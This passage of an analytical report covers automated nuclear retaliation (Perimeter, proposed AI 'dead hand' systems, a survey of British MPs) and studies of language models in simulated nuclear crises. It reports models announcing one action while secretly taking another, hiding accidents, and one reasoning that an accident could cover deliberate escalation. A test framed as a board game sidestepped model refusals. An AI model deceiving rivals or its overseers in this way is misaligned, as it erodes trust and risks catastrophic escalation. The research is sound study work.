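Petrov could reject the alarm because he knew the number of missiles, how quickly the verification had finished, and what the radar showed. If a modern program had combined the same data into the message "missile attack, confidence 98%", an officer would still have made the decision, which would have satisfied a pledge of human control. But the officer would have had no particular reason to doubt the message.

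The 98% is ambiguous. It could mean that the infrared signal matches a missile's in 98 respects out of 100, that the program recognises 98% of real launches, or that an attack is 98% likely. A president needs to know only the last of these, and it cannot be calculated without an estimate of how likely an attack was before the alarm. If the engineers leave that estimate out, people reading the score may commit the base-rate fallacy. Including it means hiding a political judgement about a rival's intentions in the software. The engineers could also let the program raise the estimate when relations get worse, but weaker evidence would then produce the same score in a crisis, when a mistake would be most dangerous.

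A more useful pledge would cover the display as well as the decision. It might require satellite and radar reports to appear separately, with the number of missiles and the assumed chance of attack beside any combined score. The Defense Innovation Unit already wants its contractors to provide transparent reasoning and a record of sources. With this information, an officer could discover within three minutes that a 98% alert rested on a single satellite, if the officer's orders allowed that much time.

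## Automated retaliation: the Soviet Perimeter system and a survey of British parliamentarians

A leader who doubts a missile warning can wait to see whether warheads land, but only if somebody can still order retaliation afterwards. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, for this purpose, and it entered service in January 1985. Two American deterrence specialists have since proposed an AI version for the United States, and two political scientists have tested whether a similar machine could help a country that was attacking its neighbour.

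### How Perimeter works

According to Podvig's *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026), Soviet forces planned from the early 1970s mainly to absorb an attack before retaliating. Retaliation required two orders. If the early-warning system detected an attack, the leadership could issue a "preliminary command". This did not launch any weapons, but it allowed command centres to transmit a launch order later. The centres would then wait for that order. They could issue it themselves only if they lost contact with the leadership and had firm evidence of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

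Perimeter used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect signs of an attack. According to Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on nuclear command, the system would stand down if the line to the General Staff stayed open and no further sign of attack appeared for 15 minutes to an hour. If the line went dead, authority to launch passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing most of the chain of command.

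Missiles carrying radio transmitters instead of warheads would then fly over the country and broadcast the launch order. Missiles in surviving silos would launch without any action by their crews, and later versions of the system could also send the order to mobile launchers, submarines and bombers. People made two decisions in this process, one in the Kremlin when the warning came and a final one in the bunker.

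In the 1970s the Soviet missile forces' command centre issued a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division raised its readiness. The others recognised the error, and a launch would still have needed a second order. Perimeter's later conditions are not foolproof either. A single nuclear explosion, from an accident or a third party's bomb, might trigger the sensors, and a conventional attack on Moscow's communications might cut the communication link. RAND lists a false indication of attack from Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, as one of three paths to an inadvertent nuclear conflict.

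### An officer or a circuit

Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's defence industry department, complained in a memorandum that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation was getting too little attention. Khodorkovsky (2026) explains in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* that under this proposal, leaders would have switched the system to automatic and told the adversary when nuclear war seemed imminent. No document shows that the Soviet system ever ran that way.

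Viktor Khalin, a retired general who worked on an upgrade after 2005, has written that Russia can now retaliate in either an "automated" mode, where an officer makes the final decision, or an "automatic" mode, where nobody does. Podvig says this capability already existed in the 1980s.

Russia has also modernised a Perimeter command post under a mountain in the Urals. Yesina (2026) reported in the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* that large quantities of building materials went there between 2018 and 2024. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) presented the work as a revival. Podvig replies that Russia never deactivated the system, and that any nuclear power would want a command post that can survive an attack.

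Podvig also doubts that the choice of mode matters much in the bunker. If an officer will turn a key whenever a red light comes on, a circuit could do the same job. This is fairly persuasive, because an officer with a dead telephone line may know nothing except what the light indicates. Petrov, by contrast, knew how many missiles his system had reported and what the radar showed. Still, an officer, unlike a circuit, might hesitate for an hour. Podvig worries more about automation at the earlier stage, when people assess the warning data and decide whether to issue the preliminary command. AI would probably also have a larger role at that stage, which involves interpreting sensor data.

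### How guaranteed retaliation could calm a crisis

Yarynich told the journalist Nicholas Thompson that Perimeter was meant partly to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders (Thompson 2009, *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*). A leader with ten minutes to judge a warning might otherwise launch for fear of never getting another chance. With Perimeter, the leader could issue the preliminary command and wait. If the alarm was false, no explosions would follow and the missiles would not launch.

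The first-strike model supports this argument. A threat to command posts raises S, the loss from being struck first, and so lowers the threshold for striking first. Perimeter would not save any cities, but it would preserve the ability to retaliate, which would lower S and raise the threshold again. It should also raise the rival's F, because killing the leadership would no longer prevent retaliation.

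Perimeter could deter the United States only if the United States knew about it, and the Soviet Union kept it secret. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, say that the United States learned of Perimeter and used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target Soviet leaders directly. But James Woolsey, a former CIA director, seemed surprised when he heard about the system. "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that," he said, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* Perimeter may therefore have done more to reassure Soviet leaders than to deter the United States.

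### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States was running out of time to respond to an attack. They warned that a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch. They considered four options. The country could build a force better able to survive a first strike, with missiles on roads and railways. It could adopt a policy of pre-emption. It could station weapons near its rivals to put them under the same pressure and push them to negotiate. Or it could build an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had already approved, and order the launch. They did not insist on the AI system, and acknowledged that AI's failures were "numerous".

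*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024) took a firmer position. It proposed that a new president go through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, software would speed up warning and show the president the chosen response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would carry out that response. The president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and notify the adversary. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on each assessment, and a person would step in if they disagreed.

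The peacetime planning is a good idea, because presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises and might have less than ten minutes to decide. But it does not require an automatic mode.

In automatic mode, the American system would also lack Perimeter's main safeguard, which is waiting for explosions. It would respond to incoming weapons, so it could launch before any had landed. Leaders would gain no extra time to find out whether an alarm was false. As with the sensors that search for missile launchers, agreement between the algorithms would help only if they made different mistakes.

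*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) described Lowther and McGiffin's original proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. In 2024 they said that their system would avoid giving AI the authority to decide, since the president would already have chosen the responses. This is true of the choice of response, but in automatic mode the software would still determine whether an attack was under way, which was the question Petrov faced.

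An American system closer to Perimeter would wait for explosions and a loss of contact, then pass authority to officers in a bunker. It would address the fear of losing the leadership without launching on a false warning. The United States might lose some missiles in silos, but it also has missiles at sea.

### Using automation to coerce

Perimeter threatened retaliation for a nuclear attack, a threat that is fairly easy to believe. A threat to start a nuclear war is much harder to believe if the target can retaliate, because carrying it out would be suicidal. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) add that the norm against nuclear use makes such threats even less credible.

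Strategists often compare this problem to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. Handing a nuclear decision to a computer might work the same way. A human leader could decide at the last moment that the threat was not worth carrying out, but a program would launch whenever its conditions were met, unless somebody had programmed it to weigh the consequences.

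Suppose a country attacks a NATO member and threatens to use nuclear weapons if the other members intervene. If abandoning the member would harm the alliance by 30 arbitrary units and a nuclear strike would harm it by 100, the alliance should intervene if it puts the chance of a strike below 30%. It might put that chance at 25% if a human will decide whether to strike and 37% if a machine will, in which case automation would deter it from intervening.

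### The experiment on MPs and the public

To test this, Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed members of the British public and of Parliament for *Delegating Destruction* (2026). In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

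In the first survey, some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision. The others read that Russian AI systems would launch automatically if they detected a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft, and that a computer would have the final say. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order, and in the second they also confirmed that the automated system was switched on. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO used force, and rated their support for British participation on a seven-point scale.

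The second survey left out the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. The third used the same milder wording, but each MP answered questions about both versions, in random order. The table shows how answers differed when the threat was automated.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
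| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Estimated chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO used force | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference; about 39% in both versions |
| Willingness to use force | Lower; 20% "strongly opposed" force, against 10.9% | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of mistaken nuclear use if NATO held back | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

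In the first survey, automation did not significantly change respondents' fear of Russia or their views on military spending and nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that any explicit nuclear threat had already pushed those opinions close to their limits.

The MPs' answers are harder to explain. Automation made them less willing to fight, although they did not think it made a nuclear strike more likely. The nine-point difference amounts to about ten people. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when nobody could bargain with the computer, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to justify to voters. Either explanation could be right, but Schwartz and Horowitz set out to test a different one, that automation deters by making the threat more believable.

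The first survey has a similar problem. Automation raised the estimated risk of nuclear use by about the same amount whether NATO fought or held back, so someone who compared only those two risks would have no additional reason to hold back. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of an accident could encourage a target to give in. That would make sense if giving in led Russia to switch the system off, but the respondents had no assurance that it would.

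### Whether the threat would work in a crisis

Survey respondents face no consequences for their answers, and a real government would have secret intelligence, allies to consult and perhaps days to think. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that public opinion constrains leaders, citing an experiment in which members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force when the public supported it. They also cite a review of 162 paired experiments, in which elites generally responded to experimental treatments in the same way as the public. *Atomic Responsiveness* likewise found that public opinion affects elite views on nuclear use, but has less effect on their views on nuclear retaliation. This evidence is a reason to take the survey seriously, though it cannot show what a prime minister would do after a real threat.

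In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to Dead Hand online, and Donald Trump responded by announcing that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. A vague remark by a former president is a poor test of the theory, but it did not make Trump back down.

Verification is a bigger problem. The respondents read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat, but after four decades specialists still disagree about how automatic Perimeter is. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that doubt could weaken the threat and leave its exact effect to later research. They suggest that a government could demonstrate its system, announce it or warn its rivals in private, and argue that even a small chance that the system is on could help. If the effect shrinks in proportion to belief, a rival that sees a one-in-four chance that the system is on would raise its estimate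 of the likelihood of nuclear use by about 3 points instead of 12. A demonstration could prove that missiles launch on a computer's signal, but not that nobody could have stopped them. The leader making the threat also has a strong reason to keep a secret override, and the rival knows this.

The leader would have to accept the risk of malfunction as well. In the survey's scenario, deploying strike aircraft is enough to trigger a launch, so the software might mistake an exercise for an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz expect some leaders to refuse such a system because of the danger of escalation and the loss of personal control. But they add that leaders may be slightly less hesitant than some people believe, since the MPs did not think automation made accidents significantly more likely.

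Even a system that never malfunctioned would be very risky, because NATO might intervene anyway. In the first survey, between 42% and 47% of respondents supported using force despite the threat. Suppose automation reduced the chance of intervention from 50% to 41%, and a human leader would never have carried out the threat. Automation would give the leader a 9-point better chance of keeping Estonia, but also a 41% chance of nuclear war. To justify that risk, the leader would have to value keeping Estonia more than four times as much as avoiding the war. If automation reduced the chance of intervention to 1%, the leader would have to value Estonia only about a fiftieth as much as avoiding the war. Real automation would therefore appeal mainly to a leader who was almost certain that NATO would give in, or who expected to lose power or die if the invasion failed.

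A less reckless leader might claim to have automated the launch while secretly keeping an override. This would avoid much of the risk but could still cause a war if the rival believed the claim. The rival would then have a reason to disable the system before confronting Russia, perhaps by hacking its sensors or cutting its communications. Russian officers could easily mistake such an operation for the start of a nuclear attack.

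## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A government can have humans make every nuclear decision and still use software to draft the options. Militaries have begun to use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for analysis and planning, and planners usually give a leader several courses of action to compare. A model that proposes nuclear threats more readily than a human planner would changes the options the leader sees. A model that overestimates a rival's aggression raises q, the leader's estimate of how likely it is that an attack is coming. Automation bias would make either distortion harder to catch. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that current AI systems could overwhelm leaders with information and worsen their existing blind spots.

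Researchers first looked for such leanings by having models play national leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in war games among invented nations. All five escalated, often unpredictably. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons, sometimes citing deterrence or the advantage of striking first. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted the models' choices. The game offered no nuclear options. The larger studies since then have included nuclear weapons but no human players.

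### Payne's simulated crises

For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two opposing fictional countries. The countries, Alpha and Beta, were modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads to Beta's 347, but only 16 army divisions to Beta's 140. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

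Each turn had three stages. Each leader first assessed the crisis, the rival's honesty and its own judgement. It then predicted the rival's next move. Finally, it announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one, which could be different. Both leaders moved at the same time, and each learned of the other's announcement and action only afterwards.

The leaders chose from a ladder of 30 actions. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Eleven ranged from diplomatic protests to all-out conventional war, and ten from nuclear signalling to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models read a description of each action but did not see its score, which ran from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Whoever chose the higher-scoring action gained territory in proportion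 to the difference in scores, and a lead of 5 points won the game outright.

Nuclear moves also had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that raised the action by one to three rungs on the escalation ladder. Only the leader whose action had changed knew it was an accident.

Nine of the games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if nobody had won by then, the leader with more territory won.

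### How often the models used nuclear weapons

Each model filled 14 of the 42 leaders' seats. The table shows in how many of those 14 the model reached or exceeded each level.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Tactical nuclear use | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Strategic nuclear threat | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| All-out nuclear war | 0 | 1, by choice | 2, both by accident |
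| Wins against the other two models | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one leader reached the level of tactical nuclear use. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which ran for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

The middle rows may slightly overstate how many leaders fired a nuclear weapon, because threats to destroy cities rank above tactical strikes on the ladder. A leader who only made such a threat would therefore count as having reached the level of tactical use. Payne mentions three strategic threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

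Claude often threatened cities but never attacked them. Gemini chose all-out war once, on the fourth turn of a game in which it had been briefed that its rival was preparing a massive nuclear strike. In *Shall we play a game?*, a plain-language account, Payne (2026) adds that the models showed little horror at the idea of nuclear war, even though they had been reminded of its effects. All three models treated battlefield nuclear weapons as just another step in escalation.

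GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when it had a deadline. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 8 of 8 seats with a deadline, compared with 1 of 6 without. It won six games with a deadline and lost all four games against other models without one. Payne suggests that OpenAI's training, in which human raters reward harmless answers, may have given the model a high threshold for escalation rather than a ban on it, but concedes that nobody outside the company can prove this.

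The first-strike model offers a simpler explanation. A leader who is behind at the deadline loses everything by waiting, which pushes the threshold for striking first towards zero for any player, however it was trained. The deadlines only fixed when the score would count and did not shorten the time a language model had to think, so the result is not evidence about rushed decisions.

### Three turns of one game

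In one game, GPT-5.2 led Alpha and Gemini led Beta. Each had read that the other side was working to overthrow its government, that defeat would mean prison or execution for its leaders, and that "all options must be considered". The deadline was Turn 20. For most of the game, GPT-5.2 had threatened stronger action than it took, and by Turn 17 it was behind on territory.

On Turn 17, GPT-5.2 announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, and did so. On Turn 18, it made a direct nuclear threat against Beta's forces but ordered only a large conventional assault.

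On Turn 19, the model playing Alpha announced a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes and privately chose to carry it out. It reasoned that it was behind on the only measure that counted, that Gemini would probably launch its own nuclear campaign, and that failing to match that campaign would leave Alpha open to coercion and a coup. It described its strikes as "strictly limited to military targets".

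For the same turn, Gemini predicted that Beta's much stronger remaining arsenal would deter GPT-5.2 from crossing the nuclear threshold, and that GPT-5.2 would order an all-out conventional mobilisation. Gemini concluded that Alpha was bluffing.

The accident rule then moved GPT-5.2's action up three rungs, from strikes on military targets to an attack on the capital and cities. GPT-5.2 won by knockout, one turn before the deadline. It had chosen only the strikes on military targets, but a real government under attack would have had no way to tell that the further escalation was accidental.

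GPT-5.2 struck because it predicted an attack and aimed to retaliate in the same turn, which resembles Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Eighteen turns of empty threats led Gemini to make the opposite mistake and underestimate the probability of an attack.

### Threats, concessions and accidents

Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The leaders issued 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the rival stepped down on the next turn in 27% of cases. The other 73% includes both rivals who escalated and rivals who carried on as before, so the figures clearly show that most threats failed but are weaker evidence that threats provoked counter-escalation.

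Nuclear moves were no more effective at making rivals step down. Rivals did so after 25% of moves at the level of nuclear signalling or above. For moves at the level of tactical nuclear use or above, Payne gives 18% in one place and 14% (4 of 28) in another.

No simulated leader chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. Leaders sometimes reduced the violence, but the mildest action they took was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which they chose 45 times in about 650 decisions.

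Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The simulation told leaders about their own accidents and prompted them to consider telling the rival, but none did. One reasoned that it could use its accident as cover for deliberate escalation. Rivals usually attributed accidents to an aggressive character, which Payne treats as a well-known human error. But in these games it was often a reasonable guess. When Claude took an action between nuclear demonstration and tactical use, it went beyond its announced intention 70% of the time, far more often than accidents occurred.

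This result is discouraging for confidence-building measures, because a hotline reduces the danger of an accident only if the side that had the accident admits it and the other side believes them.

The study's forecasting task may be the closest to what a military staff would ask of a model. Claude's predictions of the rival's next action were off by an average of 85 points on the hidden scale, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. On that scale, 75 points separate all-out conventional war from moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. Gemini tended to overpredict the rival's aggression, and GPT-5.2 to underpredict it. Advice with Gemini's bias would make a leader more inclined to strike first, while advice with GPT-5.2's bias would make waiting look safer but might also encourage the leader to push a rival too far.

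### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing models. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, and the AI company Scale AI built it from 151 scenarios written by two specialists in international relations. Of the scenarios, 76 concern escalation in a crisis, and 25 each concern arms control, non-proliferation (stopping another state's nuclear programme) and proliferation (whether to build nuclear weapons).

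In each scenario, a model recommends a course of action to a named state. In the escalation scenarios, its options are no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, and the threat or use of nuclear force. The scenarios have no right answers, so the researchers measured how often each model chose each option, and how much that changed when they named a different state, added sentences about a threat to the state's survival, or repeated the same prompt. They varied the state and the wording to turn the 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Eight models each answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers.

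In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose both no escalation (58%) and nuclear use (1.9%) more often than any other model.

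A model that was cautious in one kind of decision was not always cautious in another. Claude was among the least forceful in a crisis, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. GLM and Gemini declined about 70% of the time, while GPT-5.2 cooperated in 56% of its answers. Every model usually chose a middle course when asked how to respond to another state's nuclear programme, and all eight rejected building nuclear weapons at least 99% of the time. A defence ministry that tested a model only on crisis escalation would therefore learn little about its advice on a treaty.

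The models' answers also depended on which state they were advising. Averaged across models, the share of nuclear answers was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some of it may be accurate. Pakistan, for example, does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. But an Indian planner might ask a model the same question to predict what Pakistan would do. If the model exaggerated Pakistan's readiness to use nuclear weapons, the planner would have more reason to recommend an early strike.

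The share of nuclear answers rose significantly for only three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points, when added sentences described a threat to the state's survival and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. GPT-5.2's share rose by 4 points, a much less dramatic change than under Payne's deadlines.

A model's five answers to an escalation prompt all agreed only 43% of the time. DeepSeek was the least consistent (25%). Gemini was the most consistent (72%), but it also chose nuclear use most often.

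### Comparing the two studies

Nuclear use in 20 out of 21 games does not necessarily contradict nuclear use in under 2% of answers, because the first figure counts games and the second counts individual answers. An average game in Payne's study had about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of all games would include at least one use. About 600 of Payne's decisions came before the final turn of a game, and only 28 of those (less than 5%) were at the level of tactical nuclear use or above.

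The gap is wider for threats and signals. About 44% of those 600 decisions were nuclear moves of some kind, compared with 8% to 23% of the benchmark's answers. In both studies, models used nuclear weapons in a small share of decisions and threatened to use them much more often. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues also found that nuclear use was rare, and their finding that escalation was hard to predict fits the benchmark's inconsistent answers. The newer work casts doubt on the idea that a model has one fixed level of aggression.

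*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), from the Sorbonne and the French research institute INRIA, tested nine models as advisers to a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest over resources. The rival had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, and the prompt included a statement to the model that its leaders expected it to win. In one version, the country was already certain to win without a nuclear strike. GPT-5.2 still launched one in all 30 English runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40% and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. But when the country was about to lose, Opus launched one in 90% of runs.

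GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, and its behaviour varied enormously.

| Setting | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Payne's games without a deadline | At the level of tactical use or above in 1 of 6 seats |
| Payne's games with a deadline | At that level in 8 of 8 seats |
| The benchmark's escalation scenarios | In under 2% of answers |
| Touchent's contest with a defenceless rival | In 90 of 90 English runs |

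In Touchent's contest, F is zero because no player can retaliate. A player that counts only its own losses therefore has no reason to wait, and GPT-5.2 behaved like one. Some models held back for reasons other than their own losses, and these are the interesting cases.

### Language, country and newer models

Touchent found that the language of the prompt affected how often some models launched. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the prompt in Japanese, its launch rate fell from 40% to zero in the version where victory was already certain, and from 93% to 17% in an evenly balanced one. Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese when its side was sure to win. Five other models launched in most runs regardless of language.

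The language the model reasoned in affected its launch rate more than the language of the prompt. Given an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning mentioned moral costs and millions of lives, though the prompt had not. Even in English, it launched in only 1 of the 13 runs in which it used moral words, compared with 11 of the other 17. Touchent did not test Russian or Chinese, so the results do not show whether ministries in Moscow or Beijing would get more cautious advice than one in Washington.

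Few tests cover models released in the second half of 2026. One informal test, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, if the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck in 32 runs when those civilians were American, but struck 26 times when they were Russian and 27 times when they were Chinese. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. The sample is small, the source is a personal blog, and the strike was not nuclear. Still, the results match the benchmark's finding that the countries named in a question can change a model's advice, and they suggest that some newer models still have this problem.

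### Whether the games invited escalation

Payne's rules rewarded aggression. More escalatory actions gained territory, so a concession nearly always lost some, and the score did not count deaths. It is not very surprising, then, that no leader conceded. A knockout also ended the game at once, so a leader who won with a nuclear attack never faced retaliation on the next turn. The games are therefore a poor test of whether nuclear threats deter.

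Some of the briefings pushed in the same direction. According to the briefing for the first-strike scenario, the rival might launch within hours, the side striking first would probably survive, and the other faced annihilation. In the first-strike model, this means a high q, a low F and an enormous S, so a leader who accepted the briefing should attack. Yet Claude began one such game by pulling its forces back, arguing that the intelligence was uncertain and that acting on it could cause the war Claude was trying to prevent.

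Payne gives three replies to the objection that the briefings primed the models. He argues that some historical background is useful because it lets models use relevant information from their training. He also points out that each model kept its own style whichever of the two countries it played, and that different models behaved very differently when given the same briefings. The last two replies show that the briefings did not fully determine the models' behaviour. But all the models played under the same scoring rules, so the differences between them cannot show how much those rules contributed to their shared tendency to escalate.

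League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, tested the role of the rules more directly, though on a very small scale. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had AI players act for two nuclear-armed nations with an old border dispute. The players could make any move and set their own goals. They avoided war, and avoided it again after one side, Red, gained new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after the researchers gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

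League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes more from the goals in a game than from the models. They admit that a few runs cannot prove this, especially since their players, unlike Payne's, did not have to pick from a menu. They propose separating the two effects with a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, varying whether the players have a set goal and whether they must pick from a menu.

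Even if they are right, the result is only partly reassuring. A real staff would probably give a model a goal, such as recovering lost territory. The staff could reduce the risk by also telling the model what the government is not willing to do to achieve that goal.

Others blame the models' training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, point out that the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and that far fewer authors have written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, while officials express their doubts in private. A model trained on public texts would learn the threats without the doubts. This is plausible, but it does not explain why League and Dawson's players kept the peace until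 they had a goal, unless having a goal made them draw on that part of their training.

Simulations have also produced results other than escalation. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes simulations in which nuclear strikes were usually limited and aimed at military targets. These simulations most often ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining after severe damage.

### Models that play a game, and people who do

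A model may treat an exercise as a game and behave differently when advising a real government. Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer a direct question about launching nuclear weapons. The high launch rates therefore come from a setting chosen to avoid those refusals. In the benchmark, which had no score or winner, models almost never refused to answer, but very rarely chose nuclear use.

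In League and Dawson's Napoleonic war games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. This is another sign that models do not always respond to the current situation. A model that repeats history like this would advise poorly in a new kind of crisis, although its mistakes would not necessarily favour escalation.

People escalate in war games too. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American game with human players that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. Nuclear use in a game therefore doesn't prove that models are more dangerous than people. Lamparth and colleagues found models more aggressive than experts, but they tested older models in a game without nuclear weapons. We won't know whether 8% or 23% is high compared with human experts until experts are given the benchmark's scenarios,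 as Jensen and colleagues recommend.

Panda and Reddie go further and argue that games between models aren't war games, because the purpose of a war game is to study human judgement. On their view, Payne's results describe language models and provide little evidence of how human leaders would fight. League and Dawson reply that people and AI will probably make future decisions together, so the AI's behaviour is worth studying in its own right. Both positions can be accepted. Data about models are a bad guide to how a war between human governments would go, but a ministry needs those data before it lets a model write its briefings.

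### Advice without authority

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will control decisions on nuclear use. No state has announced that it lets a language model make such decisions. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) states, "We do not think AI should make nuclear decisions." AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the fear of AI launching weapons has distracted attention from more realistic threats.

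Payne agrees that nobody is proposing to hand over launch decisions, and expects models to help choose targets, assess escalation and communicate in a crisis. Any of these uses could affect a leader's decisions. But a model in a ministry would have its own instructions, documents and software tools, and might behave quite differently from the same model in an experiment. Jensen and colleagues therefore want each complete system tested separately before anyone relies on it.

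Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that no war game using language models should influence policy or crisis plans without a safety case, which is a documented, auditable argument that the use is safe. One of Matlin's concerns is that models sometimes act as referees as well as players, deciding what happens after each move. If a model referee tends to describe a naval patrol as a provocation, the game will escalate even when the players are cautious, and officials who read the results may overestimate the danger of a real patrol.

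The Seoul Blueprint's nuclear clause would cover a memo on nuclear options, but a planner could probably satisfy it by reading a model's draft and passing it on. In 24% of the benchmark's escalation prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A planner who asked only once would have no reason to suspect that the recommendation could change if they asked again.

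## Machine speed in conventional war: a 2020 war game, drone clashes and the 2026 strikes on Iran

A conventional war fought largely by software might not give planners time to put the same question to a model several times or ask a colleague. According to the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2021), Chinese scholars have written about a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for people to control, and some Americans call a similar idea "hyperwar". Although neither term refers to nuclear weapons, a fast conventional war between nuclear powers could give one side a reason to use them that it would not have had in a slower war.

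### From a fast war to a nuclear one

The most obvious danger of machine speed is lost time. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird argues that a state facing autonomous weapons would fear a sudden attack that left it much weaker, and so would feel pressure to strike first. Once a war had begun, fear of losing within hours could push the same state to escalate, possibly to nuclear use. Its leaders would also have less time to communicate with the other side or look for a diplomatic way out. Laird adds that outpacing the enemy's decisions is riskier against a nuclear power than against a country like Iraq or Serbia, because the attacker needs a nuclear power's leaders to stay in control of events.

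Automated responses could also trigger each other. Navies already let some ship-defence guns fire without waiting for a person, because people react too slowly to an incoming missile. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) uses one of these guns, the Phalanx, to show how reaction times are shrinking below what humans can manage. A gun that only shoots down missiles is unlikely to start a war, but the danger is greater if both sides automate responses that hit each other's forces.

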